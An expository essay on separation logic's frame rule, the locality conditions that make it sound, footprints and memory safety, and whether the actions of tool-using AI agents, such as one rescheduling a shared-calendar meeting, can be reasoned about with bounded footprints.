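# Locality and the Frame Rule: Do the Actions of AI Agents Have Bounded Footprints?

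## What the frame rule says and which problem it solves

The frame rule is a rule of inference in separation logic, a system for proving that computer programs meet their specifications. Once someone has proved what a command does to the memory it uses, the frame rule lets them conclude that the command leaves the rest of memory unchanged. Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed separation logic around 2000 by extending Tony Hoare's older logic of programs. The survey *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) reports that Infer, a bug-finding tool based on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reached users.

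The inference is much older than the logic. People make it about actions of every kind, usually without noticing. When a plumber replaces a kitchen tap, the owner assumes the hall has not been repainted and doesn't check. AI systems now edit files, send messages and change bookings for people, who would like to reason about those actions in the same way. Whether they are justified in doing so depends on what makes the inference valid for programs, which takes a few formal concepts to explain.

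### Cells, commands and faults

In *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure*, O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang model memory as a heap, a collection of cells whose addresses are natural numbers. Each active cell contains one value. Separate from the heap is a short table of variables, comparable to a processor's registers, and a variable can hold a cell's address. In an example from O'Hearn's survey, the variable x is 10 and y is 42, while cell 10 contains 42 and cell 42 contains 10, so the two cells point to each other.

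Reynolds's *Separation Logic* (2002) gives the notation. The assertion x ↦ 3 is true of a heap that consists of exactly one cell, whose address is the value of x and whose content is 3. In x ↦ −, the content may be anything. The statement [x] := 4 writes 4 into the cell at address x without changing the variable x.

A command is anything that takes a state to one or more possible later states. Reynolds's language has four heap commands, which allocate, read, write to and dispose of cells. A program that tries to read, write to or dispose of an inactive cell causes a memory fault and aborts.

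A Hoare triple {p} c {q} consists of a precondition p, a command c and a postcondition q, where p and q are assertions. The triple is ordinarily read as true if, whenever c starts in a state satisfying p and finishes, the final state satisfies q. For example, if c computes factorials, p might be "x is a natural number" and q might be "y equals the factorial of x".

Triples have a stricter meaning in separation logic. A triple with precondition p is false if any run of the command from a state satisfying p faults. So {x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4} is true, but no triple for [x] := 4 is true if the precondition is only that the heap is empty. Under this fault-avoiding interpretation, a precondition must account for every cell the command touches, except cells the command itself allocates.

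### Why the older rule fails

Hoare's logic already had a rule for preserving facts that a command doesn't affect, called the rule of constancy. It lets programmers infer {p ∧ r} c {q ∧ r} from {p} c {q}, where ∧ means "and", provided that c modifies no variable that occurs in r. Programmers could prove a specification that mentioned only the variables a command uses, then add facts about other variables afterwards. Reynolds describes the rule as vital for proofs about sizeable programs.

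The rule is unsound for programs with pointers. Suppose x and y both have the value 10, and cell 10 contains 3. Then "cell y holds 3" is true, but it becomes false when the command [x] := 4 puts 4 into cell 10. Here x and y are aliases, which means they are two names for one cell. The proviso about variables doesn't exclude this case, because the command modifies no variable, and x and y are both still 10.

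In Reynolds's formal version of the example, x ↦ − and y ↦ 3 are each defined to describe a heap of exactly one cell, so both can be true of the same heap only if x and y are the same address. The rule of constancy would let us conclude {x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}, which therefore fails from every state that satisfies its precondition.

The obvious repair is to write the absence of aliases into the specification by hand. Reynolds tries this on a program that reverses a linked list, a chain of records in which each contains the address of the next. The program works with two lists, so the proof needs a condition that they share no records. If memory also holds a third list that the program never touches, the proof needs a further condition that this list shares no records with the first two. With n lists, there are n(n−1)/2 pairs to keep separate, which is 45 for ten lists, and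 each step of the proof must re-establish the conditions for every pair.

### The separating conjunction and the frame rule

The separating conjunction, written *, includes the missing condition in its meaning. The formula p * r is true of a heap if the heap splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying p and the other satisfying r. O'Hearn pronounces the star "and separately". One formula with nine stars can now describe ten lists that share nothing. The star behaves differently from ordinary "and". For example, x ↦ 1 ∧ x ↦ 1 is equivalent to x ↦ 1, but x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is false of every heap, since one cell cannot lie in both parts.

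In place of the rule of constancy O'Hearn proposed the frame rule:

From {p} c {q}, infer {p * r} c {q * r}, provided that c modifies no variable that occurs free in r.

(For simple assertions like the ones here, a variable occurs free in r if it occurs in r at all.) Take the same example again. The starting point is {x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}, and the fact to carry along is y ↦ 3. The frame rule gives

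{x ↦ − * y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 * y ↦ 3}.

If x and y are aliases, no heap satisfies the precondition, so the triple does not cover that case. If x is 10 and y is 42, the heap splits into cell 10 and cell 42. The command writes to cell 10, and cell 42 still contains 3.

The proviso about variables is still necessary, because the star splits the heap but not the table of variables. Suppose that x is 10, y is 42, cell 10 contains 7 and cell 42 contains 3. The command y := [x] reads cell 10 into y, so y becomes 7. Cell 42 still contains 3, but y ↦ 3 now describes cell 7, which is not active. The proviso forbids using y ↦ 3 as the frame here, because y := [x] modifies y.

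The fault-avoiding reading is just as necessary. Suppose faults did not count against a triple, and let emp assert that the heap is empty. Then {emp} [x] := 4 {emp} would be vacuously true, because the command always faults on an empty heap and never reaches an end state to check. The frame rule would then let us add x ↦ 3 to the precondition and postcondition. Since emp * x ↦ 3 is equivalent to x ↦ 3, the result would be {x ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 3}, which is false because the command changes the cell's value to 4. The rule can guarantee that cells outside the precondition stay unchanged only because the precondition of a true triple must cover every existing cell the command accesses.

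O'Hearn called the part of the state a command needs its footprint. Dinsdale-Young, Gardner and Wheelhouse (2011), in *Abstraction and Refinement for Local Reasoning*, describe it as the resource necessary for a program to operate, which includes memory the program only reads. In one of their examples, a program removes the number 3 from a set stored as a sorted linked list. It must walk the list from the start to find the 3, so the footprint is the whole stretch of list up to the 3, although most of those cells don't change. The frame is the rest of the state, which r describes. O'Hearn's principle of local reasoning is that a proof should need to cover only the cells a program accesses, and that "The value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged."

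The frame rule also guarantees that the frame does not interfere with the program, which is easy to miss. A command that works correctly on a small heap works the same way inside a larger one, whatever else the larger one contains. The blog post *Frame problems and frame properties* (2014) recounts that its author first found the rule trivial, because a program obviously does not change memory it does not use, and only later saw that it "cuts both ways". For anyone who wants to test a component by itself and then rely on it in a bigger system, the guarantee that the frame does not interfere is arguably the more important of the two.

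The frame rule does not help when data structures overlap. Reynolds considers a procedure that copies a tree-like structure by copying its left branch and then its right. If the branches are separate, the frame rule guarantees that copying the left branch leaves the right one unchanged. But the star does not hold between branches that share cells. A specification requiring only that the left branch still represent the same data afterwards would then allow the procedure to rearrange the shared cells and corrupt the right branch. Reynolds therefore had to strengthen the specification to require that every property of the old heap survive the copying.

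### The frame problem

According to O'Hearn, the frame rule's name is a homage to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969. They were trying to describe actions in logic so that a machine could work out what to do. They used "fluents" to represent the facts about a situation that can change, such as where a person is or whether it is raining. In a 1987 draft, *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy defined the problem as "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change" when giving rules for the effects of actions.

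McCarthy and Hayes encountered the frame problem when they tried to prove that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. They had to add the hypothesis that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking something up in the telephone book, because their description of looking up a number didn't imply this. They noted that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn such conditions. Twenty actions and five hundred fluents would require 10,000 statements, nearly all as trivial as the one about the telephone.

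(Philosophers later used the same name for a broader puzzle, about how any thinker manages to ignore what an action leaves irrelevant.)

For programs, the frame rule removes the need to list everything a command leaves unchanged. One proves a triple for each command on its footprint, then uses the rule to show that separate facts still hold whenever a proof requires them. O'Hearn's survey gives the example of a recursive procedure that deletes a tree, first the left branch, then the right, then the root. Its specification mentions only the tree, and the frame rule shows at each recursive call that the remaining pieces are still intact. Without the rule, the specification would need extra clauses about what the procedure does not change. Leaving these clauses out loses nothing, because Hongseok Yang proved that axioms about one cell at a time, together with the frame rule and a few standard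 rules, suffice to derive every true triple for the basic heap commands.

O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah (2023), in *Uniqueness is Separation*, call the frame rule separation logic's own solution to the frame problem, and give a short example of how it simplifies a specification. They need to guarantee that code written in C, a language without built-in protection, does not disturb the memory of a program written in a safer language. Stated cell by cell, the guarantee has three conditions: the code frees every cell that it receives and does not return, any new cell that it returns comes from previously free space, and every cell that it neither receives nor returns keeps its contents. In separation logic, a single triple describing the cells the code receives and the cells it returns implies all three.

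The frame rule solves only part of the original problem. McCarthy and Hayes considered a remedy in which an action's description lists the fluents it changes, and the reasoner presumes, perhaps wrongly, that the others stay the same. The frame rule guarantees that facts will still hold after the action, but only if the reasoner has already shown them to be separate from the footprint, and only in a world made of cells.

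### An agent and a calendar

A tool-using AI agent acts in a world that contains more than cells. The agent is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An ordinary program surrounds the model and offers it tools, such as a web search, a file editor or an email account. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool (a tool call), the surrounding program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, which then produces its next output. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or something stops it. A single tool call and the whole run, from the instruction to the final answer, both count as commands because each takes the world from one state to another.

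Suppose that an employee asks such an agent to move Thursday's budget review from two o'clock to three, in a calendar that her whole team shares. The agent lists Thursday's entries, finds the review, sees that three o'clock is free and writes the new time. As a triple, with c for the agent's run, this might be

{review ↦ 2 pm} c {review ↦ 3 pm}.

The team also has a planning meeting on Friday at 10 am, which is a separate entry. By the frame rule, {review ↦ 2 pm * planning ↦ Friday 10 am} c {review ↦ 3 pm * planning ↦ Friday 10 am}, so c leaves the planning meeting unchanged. The employee who gave the instruction surely expects this, and would also expect her colleagues' files, the company's bank balance and everything else she did not mention to stay the same.

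The rule's form alone does not justify her conclusion, because the rule does not hold for every possible command c. Suppose c writes 0 into every active cell. On a heap of one cell, it satisfies {x ↦ −} c {x ↦ 0}. If the frame rule is used to add y ↦ 3, the conclusion is false because c also sets y to 0, even though x and y are different cells and c modifies no variable. Reynolds's proof that the rule is sound relies on the locality of the commands in his language, which excludes such a command. Locality means, roughly, that extra memory neither makes commands fault nor changes what they do, and that they leave it unchanged. Programming languages can have this property because people design them to. Shared calendars, offices and the people in them are not designed to have it, so the question is whether an agent's actions there are local too, or at least local enough for some weaker form of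 the rule to hold.

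## Locality as a property of commands

The command that overwrites every active cell shows that the frame rule needs some condition on commands. Yang and O'Hearn (2002) worked out this condition in *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning*, where they proved the rule sound for programs with pointers. A command is local if it satisfies both parts of the condition, safety monotonicity and the frame property. The proof took more care than the rule's simple form suggests, and *Outcome Separation Logic* (Zilberstein, Saliling and Silva, 2023) quotes Yang and O'Hearn's warning that "it is not difficult to find situations where the rule doesn't work".

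### The two conditions

A state, written σ, is a collection of active cells with their contents. If two states σ₀ and σ₁ have no cell in common, σ₀ • σ₁ is the state that contains both. A command corresponds to a set R of pairs. The pair (σ, σ′) is in R if the command can start in σ and finish in σ′, and (σ, fault) is in R if it can start in σ and fault. A command is safe on σ if (σ, fault) is not in R.

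Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang (2007), in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, state the two conditions essentially as follows.

Safety monotonicity: if (σ₀, fault) ∉ R and σ₀ • σ₁ exists, then (σ₀ • σ₁, fault) ∉ R.

A command, modelled as a relation R, has the frame property if, whenever (σ₀, fault) ∉ R and (σ₀ • σ₁, σ′) ∈ R, there is a state σ₀′ such that σ′ = σ₀′ • σ₁ and (σ₀, σ₀′) ∈ R. In other words, if the command cannot fault on σ₀, then any run that ends in a state after starting from σ₀ combined with σ₁ leaves σ₁ unchanged and changes σ₀ only in a way the command could have changed it alone.

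Safety monotonicity means that a command that runs without faulting on some state also runs without faulting on every larger state. The frame property means that any result the command can produce on the larger state consists of the added part σ₁, unchanged, and a result the command could already produce on the smaller state.

The command [10] := 4 writes 4 into cell 10. Let σ₀ be the heap with only cell 10, containing 3, and let σ₁ be the heap with only cell 42, containing 7. On σ₀, the command's only outcome is that cell 10 contains 4. On σ₀ • σ₁, its only outcome is that cell 10 contains 4 and cell 42 still contains 7. Removing cell 42 from this second outcome leaves the first, as the frame property requires. If σ₀ were instead the empty heap, the command would fault, and neither condition would restrict what it does on larger heaps.

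Variables can be treated like cells. In the version Calcagno and colleagues use, each variable is part of the state, and the star assigns it to one side or the other. A command then faults unless its part of the state includes every variable it uses. The frame rule no longer needs its proviso, because any variable the command modifies must be in the command's part of the state and so can't also be in the frame.

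### Why the frame rule needs exactly these conditions

Suppose that a command c satisfies both conditions and the triple {p} c {q} is true. To show that {p * r} c {q * r} is also true, start c in any state σ that satisfies p * r.

1. By the meaning of the star, σ = σ₀ • σ₁, where σ₀ satisfies p and σ₁ satisfies r.
2. Since {p} c {q} is true and triples are fault-avoiding, c is safe on σ₀. By safety monotonicity, it is safe on σ.
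3. Let σ′ be any outcome of c on σ. By the frame property, σ′ = σ₀′ • σ₁, where σ₀′ is an outcome of c on σ₀.
4. Since {p} c {q} is true, σ₀′ satisfies q. The state σ₁ is unchanged and still satisfies r, so σ′ satisfies q * r.

The converse also holds, so no weaker condition is enough. Suppose the frame rule is sound for c for all p, q and r. Let σ₀ be any state on which c is safe, and let σ₁ be any state separate from it. Let p be true only of σ₀, q true of exactly the outcomes of c on σ₀, and r true only of σ₁.

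The triple {p} c {q} is true by construction, so the frame rule gives {p * r} c {q * r}. The only state that satisfies p * r is σ₀ • σ₁. Since the new triple is true, c doesn't fault on that state, which is safety monotonicity. Every outcome of c on that state also satisfies q * r, so it consists of an outcome of c on σ₀ together with an unchanged σ₁, which is the frame property.

The converse works only if some assertion is true of exactly the outcomes of c on σ₀, and a language of formulas may not contain one. Calcagno and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting any set of states count as an assertion. With a poorer vocabulary (the set of properties that a specification can mention), the frame rule can be sound for commands that are not local. For example, if assertions can express which cells are active but not what they contain, a command that adds 1 to the contents of every active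 cell never falsifies a frame, even though it is not local. A weaker form of the rule for the world outside computers might start here, since people who give instructions usually care about only some differences.

### Three commands that are not local

The command that sets every active cell to 0 never faults, so it satisfies safety monotonicity. It fails the frame property because it also overwrites the added cells. Calcagno and colleagues note that programmers cannot define such a function in the languages that separation logic deals with, and typically not in C or Java either. A program in those languages needs a cell's address to access it, and it cannot list all the active cells.

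The second command does nothing at all, except that it faults if cell 9 is active. Started on cell 10 alone, it finishes and leaves everything as it was, so {10 ↦ 3} c {10 ↦ 3} is true. Adding 9 ↦ 5 by the frame rule gives

{10 ↦ 3 * 9 ↦ 5} c {10 ↦ 3 * 9 ↦ 5},

which is false because the command faults. It breaks safety monotonicity but satisfies the frame property, since it never changes anything in the runs that it completes.

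The third command is one that programmers actually write. An allocator makes a fresh cell active and returns its address, and the simplest kind always returns the lowest address that is free. Zilberstein and colleagues use it to show how an ordinary operation can defeat the frame rule. If addresses start at 1, the allocator must return 1 on a heap without active cells, so this triple is true (its precondition also includes the variable x, which the formula leaves out):

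{emp} x := alloc() {x = 1 ∧ x ↦ −}.

Now add the frame y ↦ 2. The frame rule gives

{y ↦ 2} x := alloc() {(x = 1 ∧ x ↦ −) * y ↦ 2}.

Suppose that y is 1. Cell 1 is active from the start, so the allocator returns 2 and the claim that x = 1 is false. The allocator doesn't fault, and it leaves cell 1 and its contents unchanged. But it violates the last clause of the frame property, because it allocates address 2 on the larger heap, which it could not have done on the smaller one.

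The usual repair, which goes back to Yang and O'Hearn, is to model the allocator as nondeterministic, so that it may return any free address. The first triple is then false, since x might be any address, and the frame rule can no longer derive the false conclusion from it. The triple {emp} x := alloc() {x ↦ −} is still true. Adding the same frame gives {y ↦ 2} x := alloc() {x ↦ − * y ↦ 2}, which is correct, and its postcondition implies that x and y differ. The nondeterministic allocator also satisfies the frame property, because any address that is free in the larger heap is also free in the smaller one, so the allocator could have returned it there too.

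A real allocator can keep returning the lowest free address rather than a random one, provided that every proof about it would hold for any other choice. A specification can therefore no longer say which address the program gets.

An agent that books meetings in "the first free hour on Monday" behaves much like the lowest-address allocator. On an empty calendar it books nine o'clock, so someone who tested it there might write the postcondition "the meeting is at nine", which is false if a colleague has already taken that hour. The looser postcondition "the meeting is at an hour that was free" holds in both cases. But Monday can run out of free hours, unlike the memory model with its unlimited supply of addresses, and then the booking fails whatever the postcondition. If that failure counts as a fault, the booking breaks safety monotonicity.

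### Not changing the frame and not depending on it

Locality requires that a command leave the frame unchanged and that its behaviour not depend on the frame. The allocator and the command that faults on cell 9 meet only the first condition, so neither is local. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) shows that both conditions hold in a small memory-safe language, where a program can neither affect the parts of the state it cannot reach nor be affected by them.

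Safety monotonicity concerns only dependence, because it forbids extra state from causing a fault. The frame property covers both halves of locality. It requires the command to leave the added state unchanged, and it forbids that state from making any new outcome possible.

A command can change exactly what it is supposed to change and still fail. Suppose that a command writes 0 into cell 10, unless cell 9 is active, in which case it copies the contents of cell 9 into cell 10. It never alters any cell except cell 10. On cell 10 alone it satisfies {10 ↦ −} c {10 ↦ 0}, and with 9 ↦ 7 as the frame the conclusion is false, because cell 10 ends up containing 7. An inspection of what the command modified would find nothing wrong. (An AI agent that edits only the right file, but edits it differently because of something in another file, has the same defect.)

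Locality does permit one kind of dependence. Extra state may not add outcomes, but it may remove them. The nondeterministic allocator can return address 1 on an empty heap and can't do so once cell 1 is active. For ordinary triples this is harmless, since a postcondition that covers all the outcomes also covers any selection of them. But it matters for claims about what a command might do. Zilberstein and colleagues consider a specification according to which x = 1 and x ≠ 1 are both reachable outcomes of an allocation on the empty heap. With a nondeterministic allocator that is true, and it becomes false if the frame contains cell 1. Claims that something can happen are what a bug-finder needs, and the standard conditions don't protect them. (Their own logic secures a frame rule for such claims by other means.)

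Extra state can even remove every outcome. A command that does nothing when cell 9 is inactive and runs forever when it is active satisfies both conditions. It never faults, and on a heap with cell 9 it has no outcomes for the frame property to constrain. The conditions allow this command because the triples cover only runs that finish. Calcagno and colleagues note that a logic of total correctness, in which a triple also guarantees that the command finishes, would treat running forever like a fault. Safety monotonicity would then exclude this command. Anyone who relies on an action finishing needs this stricter version.

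### What a state must be like

Nothing in the soundness proof mentioned addresses or contents. It used only the facts that states can combine and that some pairs of states are separate. Calcagno and colleagues therefore replace heaps with any structure that supports the proof, which they call a separation algebra. It consists of a set Σ of states, an operation • that combines two states, and an empty state u. The operation is partial, meaning that some pairs of states do not combine, and two states are separate if they do. It must obey these laws:

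- The empty state adds nothing: σ • u = σ.
- Order and grouping make no difference: σ₁ • σ₂ = σ₂ • σ₁, and (σ₁ • σ₂) • σ₃ = σ₁ • (σ₂ • σ₃). If one side of an equation exists, so does the other.
- States cancel: if σ • σ₁ = σ • σ₂, then σ₁ = σ₂.

The last law ensures that removing a part from a state leaves exactly one possible remainder. Contact lists that merge duplicates would violate it. Suppose one team's list contains Ann and Bob, and merging it with another team's list gives Ann, Bob and Chloe. The other team's list may or may not have included Bob. The remainder is therefore ambiguous, so "the frame is unchanged" has no definite meaning.

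An assertion is any set of states, and p * q contains every state that one can make by combining a state in p with a separate state in q. A command is now a function f. For each state σ, f(σ) is the set of possible outcomes, or a special value ⊤ if the command can fault there. The value ⊤ counts as larger than every set, and combining it with anything gives ⊤. Calcagno and colleagues can then merge the two conditions into one. A command is a local action if, whenever σ₀ and σ₁ are separate,

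f(σ₀ • σ₁) ⊆ f(σ₀) * {σ₁}.

If f faults on σ₀, the right-hand side is ⊤ and the condition holds trivially. If f is safe on σ₀, the right-hand side is an ordinary set, so the left-hand side can't be ⊤. This gives safety monotonicity. Each member of the left-hand side must also be an outcome of f on σ₀ combined with an unchanged σ₁, which gives the frame property.

If two commands are local, then running them in sequence, choosing between them, and repeating either one are also local. So to show that every program in a language is local, we only need to check the basic commands. An agent's run is a sequence of tool calls with the model's computations in between, so it is local if every call and every computation is local, including the computations that determine the next call.

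Calcagno and colleagues also prove that if the basic commands are local, a rule for programs that run at the same time holds. From {p₁} c₁ {q₁} and {p₂} c₂ {q₂}, we can infer {p₁ * p₂} c₁ ‖ c₂ {q₁ * q₂}, where c₁ ‖ c₂ runs both programs at the same time. If the rule held for agents, an office could check two agents separately and then let them work at the same time.

Heaps are one example of a separation algebra. In another, each part of the state holds a fraction of the permission to use a cell. Two parts may share a cell if they agree on its contents and their fractions add up to at most 1. A program can read the cell with any positive fraction but needs the whole permission to write to it. Several programs can therefore read the same cell and still count as separate.

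Whether a command is local depends on which algebra one picks. Raza and Gardner (2009), in *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, illustrate this with whole numbers. If combining means adding, the command "add 3" is local: starting from 2 + 5 and adding 3 gives the same result as adding 3 to the 2 and then restoring the 5. The command "multiply by 3" is not, because it also triples the 5. If combining means multiplying, their positions reverse, and "multiply by 3" is local while "add 3" is not. (The second case has to exclude zero, since 0 × 2 = 0 × 3 violates cancellation.)

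The claim that an agent's actions are local is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as separate. A trivial choice can even make the claim true. If each non-empty state is a complete description of the world and combines only with the empty state, then every command that faults on the empty state is local, including the one that destroys everything. The frame rule is then sound but useless, because there is never a non-empty frame to preserve. Dividing the world into finer parts offers more frames but makes it harder for a command to be local.

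Whether a command is local can also depend on whether states record what is absent. Calcagno and colleagues give an example with Petri nets, which are diagrams of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Suppose that each place can hold only one token, and a transition moves a token from place a to place b. A state could be represented as the set of places that hold a token, so the transition turns {a} into {b}. But the transition is blocked if b already holds a token, so it is not local, because enlarging {a} to {a, b} makes a safe command unsafe. It becomes local if a state marks each place it covers as full or empty. The transition then needs a state where a is full and b is empty, and a full b can't be added as a frame because that state already covers b.

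The agent that moves the budget review from two o'clock to three is in the same position. If the state is a list of entries, the agent seems to need only the review, but a colleague's entry at three would block the move. If the state is made of hours, each free or occupied, the agent also needs three o'clock to be free, and the precondition should include that. Since the agent reads through Thursday's entries to find the review, its footprint is all of Thursday, but Friday's planning meeting is still in the frame.

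Calendars are easy cases because they are already data structures. Applying the definition to the rest of the world requires parts of the world that count as states by themselves, a rule for when two parts are separate, and a definite remainder when one part is taken away. It also requires knowing what the action would do on each part alone, and on which parts it would fail. A programmer can find this out by running a command on a heap with a single cell. But a physical action such as replacing a tap can't be tested in a world that contains only the tap, so somebody has to work out the answer from a theory of how the action works.

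### Defining the footprint

So far, "footprint" has meant the part of the state that a command needs to run safely. The obvious way to make this exact is to define a command's footprints as the smallest states on which it is safe. According to Raza and Gardner, this was O'Hearn's idea, and he expected a specification covering just those states to be complete, meaning that every other true triple for the command would follow from it by the frame rule and the other general rules.

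Yang discovered that it is not. Raza and Gardner explain the problem with a program that allocates a cell and immediately disposes of it:

x := new(); dispose(x)

Afterwards the cell is gone, but x still contains its address. The program is local because both of its steps are. It needs only the variable x to run safely, so its smallest safe heap is empty, and the matching specification is {emp} c {emp}. The frame rule then gives {l ↦ v} c {l ↦ v} for any cell l. But cell l affects the outcome even though the program never touches it. If l is active at the start, the allocator can't return it, so x must differ from l at the end. The triple {l ↦ v} c {l ↦ v ∧ x ≠ l} is therefore true, but we can't derive it from the specification on the empty heap.

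Raza and Gardner's definition starts from how much the smaller states already determine. Write σ₀ ≺ σ if σ₀ is a proper part of σ, and σ − σ₀ for the remainder. Locality requires that f(σ) lie within {σ − σ₀} * f(σ₀) for every such part. The intersection of all these sets is the local limit of f on σ:

L(σ) = ⋂ {σ − σ₀} * f(σ₀), taken over all σ₀ ≺ σ.

If f(σ) equals L(σ), the command's behaviour on σ follows from its behaviour on smaller states. If f(σ) is strictly smaller than L(σ), σ is a footprint. The table below shows the results for the program that allocates and disposes, where every state includes the variable x.

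| Active cells at the start | Final values of x that the local limit allows | Final values of x that can occur | Footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit, since the program faults without x | Any address | Yes |
| Cell 1 | Any address | Any address except 1 | Yes |
| Cells 1 and 2 | Any address except 1 and 2 | Any address except 1 and 2 | No |

In the last row, the state with cell 1 alone already rules out 1, and the state with cell 2 alone already rules out 2. The same reasoning applies to all larger heaps, so the footprints are the empty heap and every heap with one cell.

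Raza and Gardner prove that the footprints, so defined, are exactly the states that every complete specification of a local command must cover. Covering them is also sufficient if pieces cannot be removed from a state forever, as is the case for ordinary heaps. With fractional permissions, covering the footprints may not be enough. A read works with any positive fraction of permission, so a specification that covers fractions up to one half is complete, but so is one that covers fractions up to one quarter, and so on. No particular state has to be covered, so the read has no footprints and no smallest complete specification. A write does not have this problem because it needs the full permission.

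The frame rule still holds even though the obvious definition of a footprint fails. Everything derived from the smallest safe states is true, and the program does leave the rest of the heap unchanged. But the smallest safe states can leave out information about the command's own result. The informal notion of a footprint is therefore good enough for judging whether an agent will disturb something, but less reliable for predicting what the agent will do.

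Raza and Gardner trace the problem to how the standard model represents memory. If only cell 42 is active in a state, an allocator treats every other address as free, so adding a cell changes which addresses it may return. Their alternative model makes the free addresses explicit by letting a state include a free set, which lists the addresses that are free in the whole of memory. A command must own this set to allocate or dispose of cells. Cells in the frame can't appear in the free set, so adding them no longer changes what the allocator may return. In this model the footprints of every program are its smallest safe states, as O'Hearn had hoped.

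They also identify the general property behind this result, determinism constancy, which they call a form of strong locality. It replaces the inclusion in the definition of a local action with an equation: whenever f is safe on σ₀, f(σ₀ • σ₁) = f(σ₀) * {σ₁}. Extra state can then neither add nor remove outcomes. The equation must hold even if σ₀ and σ₁ overlap, which makes the left-hand side empty, so the right-hand side must be empty too. Disposing of a cell fails this test in the standard model. If σ₀ and σ₁ both contain cell 1, they can't be combined, but they can be once the command has disposed of the cell in σ₀, so only the left-hand side is empty. If all the basic commands of a language have determinism constancy, the footprints of every program in it are its smallest safe states.

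A state can contain at most one free set, so two programs that both allocate memory can never have separate footprints, and the rule for running programs side by side no longer applies to them. Calendars present the same choice. If an agent's footprint includes a list of all the free hours in the week, its specification can determine exactly which hour it will book, but no other booking agent can have a separate footprint. Leaving the list out means two agents can have separate footprints, but neither specification can guarantee a particular hour.

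## Programs for which locality fails

The proof that ordinary programs are local applies to a model of a computer in which there is always another free address, commands take no time, and a cell changes only when a command writes to it or disposes of it. None of these assumptions is quite true of a physical machine. Even within the model, the frame rule can fail if triples express a different kind of claim.

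### What the model leaves out

Suppose a machine has 100 cells and a program needs to allocate 5. The program succeeds when it runs alone. If it runs beside a frame with 97 active cells, its fourth allocation fails, even though neither the program nor the frame has touched the other's cells. This breaks safety monotonicity if a failed allocation counts as a fault.

When memory runs out, C's standard allocation function, malloc, returns null, a value that is not the address of any cell, instead of faulting. This preserves safety monotonicity but breaks the frame property, because malloc can return null in a larger state when it could not in the smaller one. Zilberstein and colleagues avoid this by modelling malloc as a command that may return null at any time, even on an empty heap. The model is then local, but no triple can guarantee that an allocation succeeds, and every proof about a program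 that calls malloc has to handle the null case.

The model leaves out time, because the relation R records the states in which a command can start and finish but not how long it takes. Programs on one machine compete for the processor and for its cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, so a program that takes 10 milliseconds alone may take 50 when another program is busy. Extra state can therefore make a program miss a deadline, or change its output if it reads the clock.

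In these cases the frame influences the program, but a program can also influence its frame, even when it only reads. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely on a chip. If a program accesses the same rows many thousands of times in quick succession, it can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows until some bits there flip. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues gave the first detailed report of this effect, now known as Rowhammer. They caused flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Manufacturers have since added defences, but in 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google still flipped bits in DDR5 modules, the current generation of main memory.

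Rowhammer violates the soundness proof's premise that reading a cell changes nothing. The proof is still valid, but engineers have to keep that premise true by refreshing the charges often enough and detecting suspicious patterns of access.

### Memory safety

Programming languages can guarantee some locality without anyone verifying the programs. People usually describe memory safety as the absence of certain mistakes, such as reading past the end of an array or freeing the same memory twice. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues object that programmers disagree about what counts as a mistake. They also think the mistake itself is less dangerous than what follows it. In C, the program keeps running, and what it does depends on how memory happens to be laid out. They therefore define memory safety by what it lets programmers conclude about memory that code cannot reach.

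Their running example is a procedure that decodes JPEG images inside a larger program. Proving in separation logic that the decoder leaves an unrelated window object alone requires verifying every memory access the decoder makes. In a memory-safe language, it is enough to check that the decoder has no chain of pointers to the window.

In the small language that makes this exact, a pointer is a pair (i, n), where i identifies a block of memory and n is a position within it. Arithmetic on pointers can change n but never i, so a program can't construct a pointer to a block it wasn't given. A program stops with an error if it uses a pointer that runs outside its block or one to a block it has freed. New blocks contain only zeros, so a program can't read data left over from earlier use of the memory. Programs also can't inspect i, since the identifier of a new block might reveal how many blocks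 the rest of the system has allocated.

The main theorem compares two runs of the same code that start with the same reachable memory but different unreachable memory. Either both run forever, both stop with an error, or both finish with the same reachable memory (apart from the names of new blocks) and with their unreachable memory unchanged. This gives an integrity principle, that code cannot modify unreachable memory, and a secrecy principle, that code cannot obtain any information about it, even whether it exists. The theorem is stronger than locality in one respect. A local command may run forever merely because cell 9 is active, but the theorem rules this out if cell 9 is unreachable.

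### A frame rule for unverified code

The theorem applies to buggy or malicious code, for which ordinary triples are badly suited. Even the triple {p} c {true}, which places no condition on the final state, requires a proof that c never faults. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues introduce a looser triple, {p} c {q}ₑ, which also allows c to stop with an error. The triple {p} c {true}ₑ holds for any code.

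The usual frame rule is unsound for these looser triples. Let c be the command x := [y], which reads cell y into x. On an empty heap it always stops with an error, so {emp} c {x = 0}ₑ is vacuously true. Adding the frame y ↦ 1 gives

{y ↦ 1} c {x = 0 ∧ y ↦ 1}ₑ,

which is false, because c now succeeds and sets x to 1. Without the ban on faults, something else has to stop the program from reaching into the frame.

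Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues use reachability. They write p ▷ r if the heap splits into disjoint parts satisfying p and r, and no pointer in the program's variables or in the first part refers to a block in the second. Their rule is:

From {p} c {q}ₑ, infer {p ▷ r} c {q ▷ r}ₑ, provided that c modifies no variable on which r depends.

In the example, the variable y contains a pointer to the cell that the frame describes, so no state satisfies emp ▷ y ↦ 1, and the rule no longer yields a false claim about any actual run. The condition allows pointers from the frame into the program's part of memory, but not from the program's part into the frame.

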